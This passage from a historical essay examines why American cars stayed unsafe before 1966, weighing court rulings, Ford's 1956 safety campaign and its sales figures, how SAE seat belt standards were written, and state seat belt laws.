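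Pyle based his case partly on figures. The car industry's support equaled a little more than 14 percent of the $2.96 million the Council spent on traffic programs in 1965, and about 6 percent of the Council's total income. Of the Council's 201 directors, 13 worked for carmakers, and six of those 13 dealt with the safety of their companies' own employees. A looser definition of the industry, which included tire makers, oil companies and suppliers, added another 14 directors.

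Twenty-seven directors out of 201 cannot outvote the rest, so carmakers did not run the Council. Their money could still have influenced it, because an organization can avoid offending a large donor without being told to. The money made up 14 percent of the traffic budget, more than $400,000, and the same statement that called this amount paltry also called it vital to the Council's field services, accident data and driver education.

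The Council's conduct is better evidence than its accounts. In 1958 the New York State committee on which Moynihan served asked it to rate the safety features of cars in its annual inventory of traffic safety work. The Council replied that this was against its policy. In February 1966 Pyle told Ribicoff that he saw no need for further legislation on vehicle design, and asked Congress to give the states "perhaps one last opportunity." But in October 1963 the Council had given an award for accident research to Haddon, the leading advocate of designing cars to protect people in crashes. It was evidently much more willing to honor research on crash injuries than to compare different companies' cars or ask for a law.

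The Council answered the charge of blaming drivers by saying that a driver has to cope with the car and the road as he finds them. This is sensible advice for someone about to drive home, but it doesn't justify a manufacturer building the next car the same way.

### What the courts required of carmakers

Lawsuits could in principle have made companies pay for dangerous designs without a new statute. Since a 1916 case about a collapsing wheel, American courts had held carmakers liable for negligent construction. It was much less clear whether a company had a duty to protect people in a crash that its car had not caused. Judges decided that question, and if a judge found no duty, the jury never heard the evidence about the design.

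Roy Evans died when another car hit the left side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon at an intersection. The suit on behalf of his widow and four children claimed that the side had collapsed on him because the car's X-shaped frame had no side rails. In April 1966 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. Judge Knoch, in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), wrote that the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. He added that GM could also foresee that some people would drive into water, but nobody suggested that it had to fit its cars with pontoons. He wrote that it might be desirable to require cars in which it was safe to collide, but that a legislature would have to impose that requirement.

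The comparison with pontoons is weak because cars collide far more often than they are driven into water. Judge Kiley, dissenting, cited more than 45,000 deaths a year and would have required manufacturers to provide reasonable protection in accidents that a careful driver can expect but not avoid. He also noted that GM had advertised the 1959 Oldsmobile's solid steel side rails as added protection against side impacts.

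Although Knoch did not say that Evans had driven badly, his ruling had much the same effect as the police form because it limited the manufacturer's responsibility to defects that make a car unfit for ordinary driving. In 1967 the same court, the Seventh Circuit, repeated in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* that safety standards for cars were "a legislative problem," although one judge concurred only because he felt bound by *Evans*.

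In March 1968, a different federal appeals court reversed a trial judge who had followed *Evans* in Erling Larsen's suit over the Corvair's steering shaft. In its opinion, on Justia, the court reasoned that people use cars on crowded roads, where collisions are statistically certain, so a car's intended use includes the risk of one. It cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time involved in an accident that injures or kills someone. The court held that manufacturers had to take reasonable care, given the engineering of the day, to avoid exposing people to unreasonable risk in a crash, though they did not have to build a crash-proof car.

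The court also limited a manufacturer's liability to the added harm caused by its design. If a driver would have broken an arm in a reasonably designed car but suffered a brain injury in the actual one, the manufacturer pays for the difference. GM objected that juries could not separate the two, and the court replied that they already divided damages in other kinds of cases. GM also argued that safety standards should now come from the 1966 Act, but Congress had written into the Act that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

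*Larsen* came too late to influence any car built before the Act, and earlier cases had given carmakers little to fear. In *Automobile Design* (1965), Nader blamed this mainly on lawyers, who assumed that drivers were responsible for injuries as well as accidents. Few lawyers knew where to find engineering evidence, and they often let the wreck be junked before anyone had examined it. Nader thought the law was already favorable and the major barrier was finding evidence, but the *Evans* ruling a year later showed that he had been too optimistic about the law.

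Nader's best example shows that such a case could succeed, but only slowly. A 17-year-old passenger in a 1949 Ford was thrown onto the gear lever in a collision at 20 to 25 miles per hour. The plastic knob failed to shield the end of the lever, which entered her back and paralyzed her. John Moore, the former director of the Cornell crash injury project, testified for her, and in March 1963 a South Carolina jury found against Ford. By then the design was fourteen years old, and Ford had been using a thicker knob since 1951. GM faced a bigger threat from more than one hundred suits over the Corvair, the first of which it settled for $70,000 in 1964. Nearly all of them concerned the car's handling, so they gave GM a reason to make the Corvair less likely to crash but hardly any reason to make it protect its occupants better in a crash.

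### Whether the belief held back design

Carmakers did not invent the focus on drivers. Police officers record violations because they enforce traffic law, and courts looked for a party at fault long before there were cars. Nothing about Truman's anger over drugstore licenses suggests that carmakers prompted it.

Carmakers did a great deal to sustain the belief, however, and at least some of their engineers knew better. In 1961, when GM's president dismissed crash protection as defeatism, the GM engineer Stonex wrote in a National Safety Council journal that good safety engineering both prevents accidents and provides safeguards for when people fail. He said his predecessors had done only the first. Since its own engineer could publish this, GM was not simply mistaken about where injuries came from. Most likely, the industry found a widespread belief convenient and paid to spread it.

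It is harder to say whether cars would have been safer without the belief that drivers were to blame. The belief probably reduced the number of people who asked about design at all. Some who did ask went on to seek changes. The New York committee wanted ratings, and Kenneth Roberts introduced one bill after another. But the Bureau of Public Roads is a strong counterexample. Its 1959 report doubted the nine-in-ten figure and criticized bumpers, brakes, lighting and dashboard controls, yet still advised against direct federal action, on the ground that the Constitution made federal authority "too remote and unwieldy" and that state and local authorities had to lead. Lundstrom (1970), in *A Short History of Automotive Safety Program Management, 1900-1970*, likewise blamed the limited success of voluntary safety work on a shortage of money and knowledge and on the division of programs among states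 and cities.

Roberts ran into the same obstacle in 1961 with a bill for the Commerce Department to set brake fluid standards. A Bureau official testified that the states were better placed to regulate it. Roberts replied that he was tired of holding hearings and that the department had opposed even "a very small step." Nobody could blame drivers for the quality of their brake fluid, so the dispute was about whether the federal government or the states should act.

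## Sales evidence on whether buyers wanted safer cars

When someone asked in the mid-1960s why carmakers did not design more safety into their products, Lee Iacocca, a Ford group vice president, answered, according to Time, that "styling sells cars and safety does not." If buyers did not want safer cars, it hardly mattered whether Washington or the states had the power to require them. People in the industry usually supported the claim that safety did not sell with two stories, about the 1949 Nash and the 1956 Ford.

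### The Nash belt

Nash Motors put seat belts in about 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only about 1,000 had been used. George Romney, president of Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress in 1957 that customers had wanted the belts taken out. According to Time's 1963 article *The Belts Have Fastened*, customers cut them off with razor blades.

Nash had not sold the belt as crash protection. It came with the optional reclining front seats, and the company's literature did not promote it, according to Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time*. Nash did heavily promote a seat that converted into a bed, according to HowStuffWorks' *1949-1951 Nash Airflyte*. The belt was almost certainly meant to hold a passenger who was lying down or asleep, so an owner who never slept in a moving car had no obvious reason to fasten it.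 Cornell's findings on ejection came five years later. The Nash episode suggests that people ignore a strap nobody has explained to them, and it provides almost no evidence about whether they wanted crash protection.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford did explain its equipment. In September 1955 it launched its 1956 models with safety features it called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel whose hub sat six inches below the rim, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold the glass if it broke. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional. Ronan gives retail prices of $16 for the padding and $25 for padding and belts. Curbside Classic puts a belt at about $9 per seat, so two front belts plus the dealer's $12 installation charge came to about $30.

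Ford thought it was too risky to make seat belts standard. Putting five belts, at $5 each, in each of the 1.5 million cars it hoped to sell would have cost $37.5 million, and the company did not know whether anyone would wear them.

Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. Television advertising showed a crane lifting a car by its seat belt, and dealers received brochures with photographs of crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets. In a Ford survey that Albaum cites, 60 percent of the public had heard and understood the message. At the Chicago auto show, 31 percent of the visitors who said they would like a Ford gave safety as their main reason, but only 14 percent of people who bought a 1956 Ford did. Perhaps some visitors said safety because it sounded sensible. Many of the buyers must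 also have chosen their cars after the safety advertising had stopped.

Ford ended its safety campaign early. Chevrolet began to increase its sales lead over Ford in late December 1955, and in late January Ford's top management ordered the publicity staff to play down safety. New advertisements without the safety theme appeared in March, and by late summer Ford was advertising styling, horsepower and speed.

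### Ford against Chevrolet

The industry concluded that Ford had tried to sell safety and lost to a competitor whose slogan was "the hot one's even hotter." Ten years later, Time magazine still called the 1956 Ford a "dud." Weingroff, writing for the Federal Highway Administration in 2021, also says the model did not sell and that the industry then dropped safety from its sales pitches.

Ronan rejected this account in 1979. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6 percent. The Ford Motor Company's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. Some officials in the Ford division thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they would otherwise have expected in such a bad year.

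However, these company totals make Ford's performance look better than it was, because Ford's total includes Mercury and Lincoln and GM's includes all its other makes. Ronan also gives the shares of the two makes that were competing directly.

| Share of the US car market (percent) | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 21.9 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| Chevrolet | 22.8 | 26.3 | 24.3 |

Chevrolet's lead over Ford grew from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points in the year of Ford's safety campaign, and Ford overtook Chevrolet the year after. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* reasonably finds little evidence of a sales calamity, but its claim that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet does not fit these figures. The figures give some support to the industry's reading.

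The sales figures are inconclusive because the two cars differed in too many other ways. GM had substantially restyled the Chevrolet for 1956, whereas Ford had hardly changed its car and was expecting a disastrous year. McNamara may have promoted safety partly because he had little else new to advertise, although Ronan thinks he also believed in it. Chevrolet was also advertising its stock car racing wins. Ford promoted power alongside safety, so buyers did not face a plain choice between the two. Its advertisements gave roughly equal space to styling, safety and performance, and the most powerful standard Ford went from 162 to 200 horsepower that year, against 170 for the Chevrolet, or 205 with an optional engine package.

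A proper test would have been to sell the same car with safety advertisements in some cities and without them in others. Because the campaign ended early, a crude comparison can be made between sales during it and after it. If the safety advertisements had been driving customers away, Ford should have recovered once they stopped, but Chevrolet kept its substantial lead for the rest of the season. Ford did recover in 1957, but by then, according to one account reported by Curbside Classic, it had more exciting cars to promote.

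It also isn't certain that poor sales ended the campaign. Nader wrote that in December 1955 a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, Harlow Curtice, telephoned Ford's vice president for sales to object. GM supposedly feared that advertisements about collisions would make driving less appealing and hurt every company's sales. If so, a competitor helped end the campaign before sales could show whether buyers wanted safer cars. Ronan tells the same story but takes it from Nader, and Ford was falling behind at the time, which gave its managers reason enough to change course without the call.

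The campaign did affect Ford's competitors. GM had said it would not offer seat belts, but by late fall 1955 it was offering them as an option.

### Orders for belts and padding

Orders for optional safety equipment are better evidence of demand for safety than sales of whole cars, which also depended on styling and engines. A buyer considering a seat belt had already chosen a Ford and was deciding only whether the belt was worth the money.

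In November 1956 Ford announced that one buyer in seven (14 percent) had ordered belts and 45 percent had ordered padding. Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2 percent, and does not explain the difference. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) applies the 14 percent to the whole Lifeguard package, which can't be right, because three of its five features were standard. Ford pointed out that only 6 percent of customers had ordered tinted glass in its first year and only 4 percent power steering. The comparison is a little generous to belts, since power steering cost far more than a $9 belt. Still, demand for belts surprised the company. McNamara testified that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month for aircraft had to make 1,000 a day, and that dealers ran short.

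Other companies sold belts that year with much less promotion. Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* reports that Chevrolet offered belts and a padded dashboard without promoting them heavily. Ronan estimates that 5 to 7 percent of all buyers of 1956 cars bought belts. Ford's rate was 11.2 percent, which implies a rate of 3 to 6 percent for all other companies, so belts sold two to four times as well at Ford. Part of that gap may come from people who already wanted belts and went to Ford to get them. The rest suggests that explaining the equipment created demand for it. Still, at least six out of seven Ford buyers did not order a belt, although most car owners that year understood what belts were for.

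Sales of padding are better evidence of demand for crashworthiness than sales of belts, because padding protected people without their having to do anything. It cost nearly twice as much as a single belt, and about three times as many people ordered it, though some of them may just have liked the look of it. People had many objections to wearing belts. They worried about being trapped in a burning or sinking car, although the Cornell project found fire in only 0.2 percent of injury-producing accidents and submersion in 0.3 percent. They had better reason to worry about their clothes. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organization, tested belts in 1956, every color stained the test fabric to some degree. In 1966 Time reported that only 36 percent of drivers who had belts used them all the time. Someone who refused a belt for reasons like these might still have been happy with a steering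 column that collapsed in a crash.

The same dislike of belts undermines Ronan's claim that Ford's retreat delayed belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. His total relies on Ford's estimate that belts in all vehicles would save 20,000 people a year, but nobody could have put belts in every car on the road at once, and most people would not have worn them all the time.

Buyers' tastes changed within a few years. Seat belt sales tripled between 1960 and 1962, to $63 million a year, and in early 1963 they were twice the 1962 rate, partly because some states had begun to require belts. Gasoline stations that sold and installed belts for $5.95 gained 50,000 new charge-account customers. Only 8 million of the country's 65.5 million cars had belts then. Time reported that belt makers, who had "got fooled once before" by Ford's campaign, now expected the demand to last.

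### Cars nobody could buy and polls that named no price

Ford was selling additions to an ordinary car. Liberty Mutual's Survival Cars came closer to a car designed as a whole for crash protection, though Frank Crandell, the insurer's chief engineer, had started from standard production models. Carmakers derided the Survival Cars, but no company put one on sale, so there are no sales to show whether customers wanted one. Albaum reports that car insurers then did no work on safety design for a decade, although by 1966 Liberty Mutual had built another demonstration car, a Chevrolet Bel Air with high-backed seats and an automatic fire extinguisher.

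Opinion polls reached people who were not shopping for a car. In April 1965 Gallup asked a national sample whether there "should or should not be a law" requiring new cars to have safety belts. Fifty-five percent said there should, 15 percent said there should not, and 29 percent had no opinion. In April 1966 Gallup told people there was talk of higher safety standards for future cars and asked whether these should be set "by the Federal Government, by the automobile industry, or both." Twelve percent chose the government, 29 percent the industry, and 55 percent both, and 4 percent had no opinion.

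Albaum points out that the second question gave people no way to oppose higher standards or to leave them to the states. Its results therefore show whom people trusted to write the standards, not how many people wanted them. The 1965 question is better, but the major manufacturers had already made front belts standard, so respondents gave up very little by saying yes. Neither question mentioned a price. Still, the polls suggest that active hostility to safety equipment was uncommon. A person could also favor a law and decline to pay for a belt without contradicting himself, especially if he thought he drove better than the people the law was meant for.

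### What a buyer could find out

The Senate Commerce Committee's June 1966 report, *Traffic Safety Act of 1966* (1966), called the individual buyer "incapable of evaluating the comparative safety of competing model cars," in a passage that Albaum quotes. That doubt applies to all these sales figures. The report held both industry and government responsible for supplying better information.

A customer in 1956 could compare the horsepower of a Ford and a Chevrolet from their specifications and judge the styling by looking. He had no similar number for how badly each car's steering column would injure his chest in a crash, because there was no public injury data by make and model. The closest thing to a comparison was Ford's set of crash photographs, but Ford had an interest in the sale.

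Even a single belt was hard for buyers to judge. Consumers Union bought 39 brands in 1956 and tested them with methods devised at Cornell's Aeronautical Laboratory. Two-thirds failed, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buckles broke and stitching tore, and customers could not have spotted these weaknesses in a shop. Suppose a buyer would pay $20 for a belt that works, and knows that one brand in three does, but not which. A belt of unknown quality is then worth less than $7 to him, so he turns it down at $9 even though he wants one that works. The maker of a good belt loses too, because it can't charge more for quality that customers can't see.

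Expert advice did not necessarily help buyers judge seat belts. The Autopian's *Some People Hated Seatbelts in the 1950s* describes a 1957 debate in the magazine Motor Trend. The California Highway Patrol, which had belts in 730 of its 807 patrol cars, said officers had walked away from terrible crashes. A. J. White, director of a crash-testing organization, replied that lap belts swung people's heads into the steering wheel and dashboard, and that motorists were better off without them. White was wrong that motorists were better off without belts, but a lap belt does leave the head and chest free to move, and an ordinary reader had no way to tell which side to believe.

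Nader argued that the public had never had the information, or the quality of competition, to make "effective demands through the marketplace" (quoted in Gringhuis, 1969, *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed*). Gringhuis found that Nader's book did not appear to have directly influenced the industry's print advertising, though it had a large effect on the government.

Lack of information can explain weak demand for safety, but it does not prove that informed buyers would have wanted safer cars. Many might still have preferred a restyled Chevrolet. Ford's orders show that a substantial minority of buyers would pay for protection once a company had explained it, and that nearly half would pay for a kind they never had to think about again. That was enough to keep belts and padding on the options list, but it was a much weaker reason to redesign a car's structure. A dealer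 can bolt belts into one car in seven, while a stronger body has to go into every car of the model, including those sold to people who would not have paid for it.

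## Committee and hearing records on who wrote the voluntary standards

Only the manufacturer can decide to put a part into every car of a model. SAE committees wrote the standards that might have influenced this decision, and in 1962 half the members of the seat belt committee worked for carmakers. According to the industry-control explanation, the standards required so little because of this carmaker presence. Seat belts allow a fairly direct test of that explanation, because a federal agency wrote its own belt specification in the same period.

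### How an SAE standard was made

In August 1962 a House subcommittee considered a bill to let the Secretary of Commerce set compulsory standards for seat belts. The AMA sent it a letter with the SAE committee's membership list attached. The list, printed in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Automobile Seat Belt Standards* (1962), has 18 names. Nine members worked for carmakers: three for Chrysler, two each for Ford and GM, and one each for American Motors and Studebaker. The chairman came from Chrysler and the vice chairman from Ford. Of the other nine, two came from belt makers, two from insurance, and one each from the National Safety Council, Consumers Union, the University of California, the Cornell crash injury project and the Air Force. The Air Force member was Colonel Stapp, known for his rocket sled tests.

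The panel therefore included several of the country's leading crash researchers, and SAE rules told members to act as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Henry Wakeland, a consultant and former carmaker's engineer, said in a statement supporting the bill that three-fourths of the committee had to agree on a draft, and then three-fourths of a higher SAE council had to approve it. SAE printed the approved standard in its handbook and could revise it later. Industry paid for all the committee work, and SAE set the budget each year.

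A draft needed votes from 14 of the 18 members, so any five could block it. The nine carmaker employees needed at least five outsiders to pass a standard, but five of them could block one. The nine outsiders could also block a draft, but that helped them much less. When a draft failed, things stayed as they were, which suited a company that did not want to change its cars. An outsider who voted down a weak standard might be left with a weaker one or none. The easiest drafts to pass were therefore those that matched what every company already built.

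The 1961 recommended practice for belt anchorages shows how a voluntary standard could accommodate manufacturers. SAE approved it in November, after the major manufacturers had already committed to anchorages in their 1962 models. Its strength requirement was serious, since the car's structure had to withstand a 5,000-pound pull on each of two belts at once. But it recommended anchorages for only two people in the front seat. Elsewhere a manufacturer could provide an "attachment point," which could be a dimple in the metal marking where a belt might go.

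SAE also stated in a notice printed with its standards that they were "advisory only" and that nobody had agreed to follow them. A company could ignore a standard that its own engineers had voted for.

### The AMA and the belt standard

In 1955 the AMA set up its own committee to study whether the industry needed an official position on seat belts. GM dominated the association, which Ford had not yet joined, and GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired the committee. Engineers from six companies, including Ford, signed the report. Ronan quotes its conclusions that belts were not essential for safe driving and that it would be unethical to recommend them until engineers knew whether they helped or harmed people in major collisions. The report also said that companies could not legally justify offering belts as an option.

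The evidence that seat belts caused injuries was poor. The committee was impressed by tests at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into window washers' belts and dropped them in a cage. Cornell's researchers, who had studied real aircraft crashes, found that belts hardly ever caused injuries. In a small study that was much more relevant than the dog tests, Ford compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them in similar crashes, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60 percent.

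Ford and Chrysler rejected the AMA report, which the association never published, and both companies went on to offer belts. GM could get its view into a joint report but could not make its two main competitors follow it, so the industry was less united than the industry-control explanation sometimes suggests.

The AMA was more successful against a rival standard. In November 1954 the American Standards Association, a private body that coordinated national standards, met with belt makers, insurers and others to start work on a seat belt standard. Most of them wanted to go ahead. The AMA called the project premature and said it would duplicate SAE's work, although it admitted that SAE would not finish until the late 1950s. The association dropped the project after a ballot showed no consensus. But SAE published its first belt specification in November 1955, perhaps because it had seen that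 someone else was willing to write one.

By 1961 the SAE specification, known as J4, was a performance standard, which sets the result a product must achieve in a test, rather than a design standard, which sets the parts or shape it must have. A laboratory pulled on three belts with a padded block the size of a person's midsection. Each belt had to hold 4,000 pounds without slipping more than an inch, and its buckle then had to open with a force of no more than 45 pounds. The machine applied the load slowly, so the test did not reproduce a crash. J4 also covered only the belt, and a footnote warned that a belt meeting the standard might still pull out of the car's floor.

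The required belt strength had changed several times, and Wakeland listed the changes in order. The last column of the table gives the weight of the heaviest person each belt could hold at 20 g, the level the American College of Surgeons had asked for in 1955. The calculation excludes any force taken by the legs or the seat.

| Specification | Required load (pounds) | Heaviest person held at 20 g (pounds) |
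|---|---|---|
| Federal standard for aircraft belts, 1950 | 3,000 | 150 |
| First SAE specification, 1955 | 3,000 | 150 |
| GSA specification for government cars | 5,000 | 250 |
| SAE specification as revised by 1961 | 4,000 | 200 |

SAE began with the aircraft figure and raised it only to 4,000 pounds, after the GSA had adopted 5,000. Wakeland pointed out that one type of belt and buckle worked well up to 4,000 pounds, while other types could withstand 5,000. SAE could have defined two grades, but it defined only one, so a state that had adopted the SAE standard could not reject the weaker belts, and makers of stronger belts had to advertise that they met the federal specification instead.

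This is good evidence for the industry-control explanation, since people outside the industry wrote a stricter standard with access to the same knowledge. But the effect on safety was probably modest. A 4,000-pound belt met the surgeons' request for anyone weighing up to 200 pounds, and two-thirds of the brands that Consumers Union tested in 1956 had failed to meet minimum standards. For people who bought those brands, SAE's choice of the lower figure mattered less than the fact that nobody could take the belts off the market.

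The belt makers tried to solve that problem themselves. In July 1961 they formed the American Seat Belt Council, which hired an independent laboratory to test members' belts against the SAE standard, using samples from factories and shops. The council could expel members whose belts failed. A year later it had 33 active members and knew of 37 companies that had not joined. Robert Davis, whose company was a member, told Congress there would be little need for a law if every manufacturer belonged, but he supported regulation because many did not.

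The AMA said it agreed with the bill's objectives, but it asked Congress to make the Secretary's standards conform to those of "nationally recognized professional societies." SAE itself discouraged legislators from writing its standards into law, because it revised them often. If Congress had accepted the AMA's request, the SAE committee's standard would have become the limit on what the government could require, and five members could have kept it there. The AMA also argued against Kenneth Roberts's bill on government cars. According to the Federal Highway Administration, it testified that new standards would duplicate existing ones and add needless expense.

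### Why better latches came sooner

Ford's 1956 models, which had stronger latches, went on sale nine months after Cornell recommended better latches and seat belts. The Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 3* (2024) summarizes a magazine's survey of the 1957 models. The survey mentions stronger locks or safety latches on Fords, Mercurys, Nashes and all of Chrysler's makes, but none on GM's cars. However, a magazine's list of new features is weak evidence that GM had done nothing.

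GM's safety engineer, Gandelot, doubted Cornell's evidence on ejection. When a reporter asked him about it, he suggested that many people had opened the doors themselves to escape. Ten years later, in July 1965, Senator Robert Kennedy asked GM's top executives about a Cornell survey that rated GM's door hinges worse than other companies'. Time reported that none of those present had seen it.

Better latches were probably easier to adopt than belts for several reasons. A car needed a latch anyway, so a better one cost only the difference in price, whereas belts were a new expense. Drivers didn't have to do anything new. Latches also didn't remind showroom customers of collisions, which was GM's main worry about selling safety. And Ford could change its own latches without a committee vote or any promise from Chevrolet.

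A steering column that collapses on impact also works without the driver's help and is hardly visible, yet it came much later. Ford's recessed steering wheel of 1956 left the shaft behind it in place. Changing the column took more engineering than changing a latch.

The latches rule out the strongest form of the industry-control explanation, that carmakers rejected every safety idea from outside. They accepted this one within a year or two, though no law required it. Their control determined which improvements came first. In July 1965 testimony that the Cry Wolf Project reproduces, GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, told Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee that the company's policy was to keep safety devices optional "until a very high proportion of the customers select the item," unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard. Under that rule, even the padding that 45 percent of Ford's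 buyers ordered in 1956 might have stayed optional. A stronger body could never have met the sales test, because customers had no chance to select one.

### Agreements among competitors

Representative Bennett worried that a company that added safety features alone would lose customers. The companies could have avoided this by adding them together, but an agreement to do so could have violated antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition. An agreement to install a feature in 1960 can also be an agreement that nobody will install it in 1958. SAE's notice that nobody had agreed to follow its standards, which left companies free to ignore them, may have been a precaution against this kind of charge.

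Senator Paul Douglas gave Congress three options in 1956. Immunity from antitrust law would have let the companies agree, but left them to decide what to install and when. Having a public body such as Cornell write the industry's standards would have taken the drafting away from the companies, though they could still have ignored the result. Legally binding national standards would have removed the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

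In April 1966, John Bugas, a Ford vice president, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the carmakers would have pooled their safety information if they had not feared antitrust prosecution. He said the Justice Department was already investigating them over their work on devices to reduce exhaust pollution. Time reported that the next day Warren Magnuson read out a reply from Donald Turner, the head of the department's antitrust division. Turner confirmed the investigation but said it concerned joint efforts "to suppress, not to promote" such devices. He wrote that antitrust law had not prevented companies from developing safety devices together or exchanging information about standards, as long as they did not attach unduly restrictive agreements.

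The pollution case shows why the government was suspicious of joint programs. In 1953 the carmakers agreed to research exhaust pollution together, and this agreement was central to the suit the department brought in 1969. The carmakers defended it as ordinary cooperation, but according to Pop History Dig, few advances in pollution control had reached new cars in the meantime.

Fear of prosecution could well have stopped the companies from promising one another to install belts or new steering columns by a fixed date, but they still studied belts together in 1955 and funded Cornell's research through the AMA from 1958. Nor does that fear explain GM's earlier refusal to help Cornell, since paying for a university's accident research involved no agreement about what anyone would build. When Ford offered the project a large contribution, its director, John Moore, declined to take money from a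 single company because it might look like bias. Chrysler agreed to match Ford's contribution, but GM's engineering vice president said the company had no interest, and GM's president, Harlow Curtice, upheld the refusal.

### GM's two figures for safety spending

On July 13, 1965, GM's chairman and president appeared before Ribicoff's subcommittee with a prepared statement, Donner and Roche's *General Motors contributions to automotive safety* (1965). In the best-known exchange of that year's hearings, they put the company's spending on safety at about $1.2 million under questioning, or about 0.07 percent of the previous year's $1.7 billion profit. GM later restated its spending as $193 million, or 11 percent of that profit.

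The difference is too large to be an accounting mistake, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of safety work. The smaller one is plausible for research into accidents and injuries. To reach $193 million, GM presumably had to count ordinary engineering and testing of parts such as brakes, steering and lights. That isn't dishonest in itself, because better brakes do prevent crashes. But GM had to develop brakes for any car it sold, so a total that includes them is a poor guide to how much it spent on protecting people once a crash had begun, and the smaller figure doesn't show that either.

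GM's $1.2 million for one year was tiny next to its profit, but it would have paid for Cornell's entire crash research project from 1955 through 1957. Ford and Chrysler together gave the project $600,000 over those three years, which was half its budget. Finding out how cars injured people was cheap for a company of GM's size, and the large expense came afterward, in changing the cars.

### The counterproposal of 1966

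By April 1966 the Senate was considering a stricter bill than President Johnson had proposed, with standards starting with the 1968 models instead of the 1970 models. As an alternative, Bugas proposed that the carmakers police their own safety through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman.

The plan for voluntary standards with an antitrust exemption was essentially Douglas's first option from ten years earlier. It would have addressed the industry's complaint about antitrust law, but it offered the public very little. If each member of the board had one vote, the chairman could have lost every decision four to one. Standards would still have gone no further than the company presidents wanted.

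The senators were unimpressed, and the industry then tried to amend the government's bill. The Justice Department told Magnuson's committee that the industry's amendments had "at least six basic shortcomings," including the delay it expected if standards went through the VESC, the states' joint equipment body. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that by September the carmakers said they supported the new law as long as the government was "reasonable" about the standards. The AMA had hired Thomas Mann, a former under secretary of state, as its president at about $100,000 a year to make the carmakers' case in Washington.

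### Expertise, lead time and cost

The carmakers had a better case than Bugas's proposal suggests. They employed most of the people who knew how to design a car for mass production, some of whom wanted safer cars. Alex Haynes, who sat on the SAE belt committee, had started Ford's crash research and pressed the company to offer belts. A government office without engineers like him could easily have required the wrong thing. J4, for example, applied only to lap belts, and if Congress had permanently required lap belts in 1955, it might have delayed a better design. SAE standards had an advantage over a statute because SAE could revise them as engineers learned more.

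Manufacturers also had to design, test and make tools for a new part well before a model went on sale, and a change to the steering or the frame affected other parts. Even a small part was expensive across a whole production run. In 1966 GM recalled 1.5 million cars to fit a splash plate that kept slush from jamming the accelerator. The recall cost $3 million, or $2 a car, and Ford had expected a set of belts to cost more than ten times as much per car.

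Front belts became standard nine years after Cornell recommended them. Lead time can account for a delay of only two or three years, and belts did not require a new body. Cost better explains the delay in structural changes, although GM's profits suggest that it could have paid for much more than it did.

Expertise is a reason to have carmakers' engineers help write standards, but not a reason to let them block the standards or let their employers ignore them. In its comments on the 1962 belt bill, the Commerce Department noted that federal agencies already used industry standards in legally binding rules. The Federal Aviation Agency's orders on aircraft equipment incorporated standards written by industry bodies, and the Interstate Commerce Commission's rules for commercial trucks referred to SAE standards. Wakeland wanted Congress to add a sentence to the belt bill requiring the Secretary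 to consult all the professions and interests concerned, without giving any of them "an effective veto."

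## State laws compared

A state legislature could require changes to cars without engineers voting for them, and a carmaker that disliked the law could not block it in committee. In the early 1960s several states required seat belts, and in 1964 front belts became standard in new American cars. No state did anything comparable for steering columns, doors or the structure of the body. Divided jurisdiction can explain why cars stayed dangerous only if it also explains why the states succeeded with belts and went no further.

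### Seat belt laws

Wisconsin was the first state to require seat belts in new cars. According to AAA Northeast, its law of September 25, 1961 required them in the front seats of all new cars. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet (1963) counted five states with belt laws in February 1963. Wisconsin's had applied since 1962, Virginia's and Mississippi's took effect in 1963, Rhode Island's was due in 1964, and New York's was due in 1965.

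New York was the biggest of these markets, and State Senator Edward Speno led the campaign there. The state had already legislated when the major manufacturers announced in 1961 that all their 1962 models would have belt anchorages. SEMA Action Network's *New York Vehicle and Traffic Law* reproduces the state's rule on the belts themselves, which barred anyone from selling or registering a 1965 or later model built after June 30, 1964, unless it had at least two front belts that met the state motor vehicle commissioner's standards. The version published by the New York State Senate also requires a belt for every rear passenger starting with the 1967 models, one model year before the first federal standards.

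According to the Federal Highway Administration, Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council told Ribicoff in 1966 that these state laws were the main reason carmakers had adopted belts. Pyle had a motive to credit the states, since he was asking Congress to leave car design to them. Others credited the companies. The American Medical Association commended them in June 1961 for fitting anchorages. At the 1962 hearing of the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, Representative Paul Schenck of Ohio attributed the anchorages to "voluntary action of the industry."

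The dates partly support Pyle. Wisconsin's law did not change cars elsewhere, and belts remained optional in most states for another two years. They became standard nationally in January 1964, six months before New York's deadline. But the companies were under other pressures. Belt sales were already rising fast, and Representative John Kyl of Iowa had introduced a bill in January 1961 to require belts in every new car sold across state lines. Early in 1963 Ford reportedly proposed to the AMA that all companies fit belts from 1964. According to Automotive Fleet, some competitors suspected Ford of trying to offset bad publicity about its racing. New York's law probably sped up a change that was already likely.

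### Why a cheap part spread

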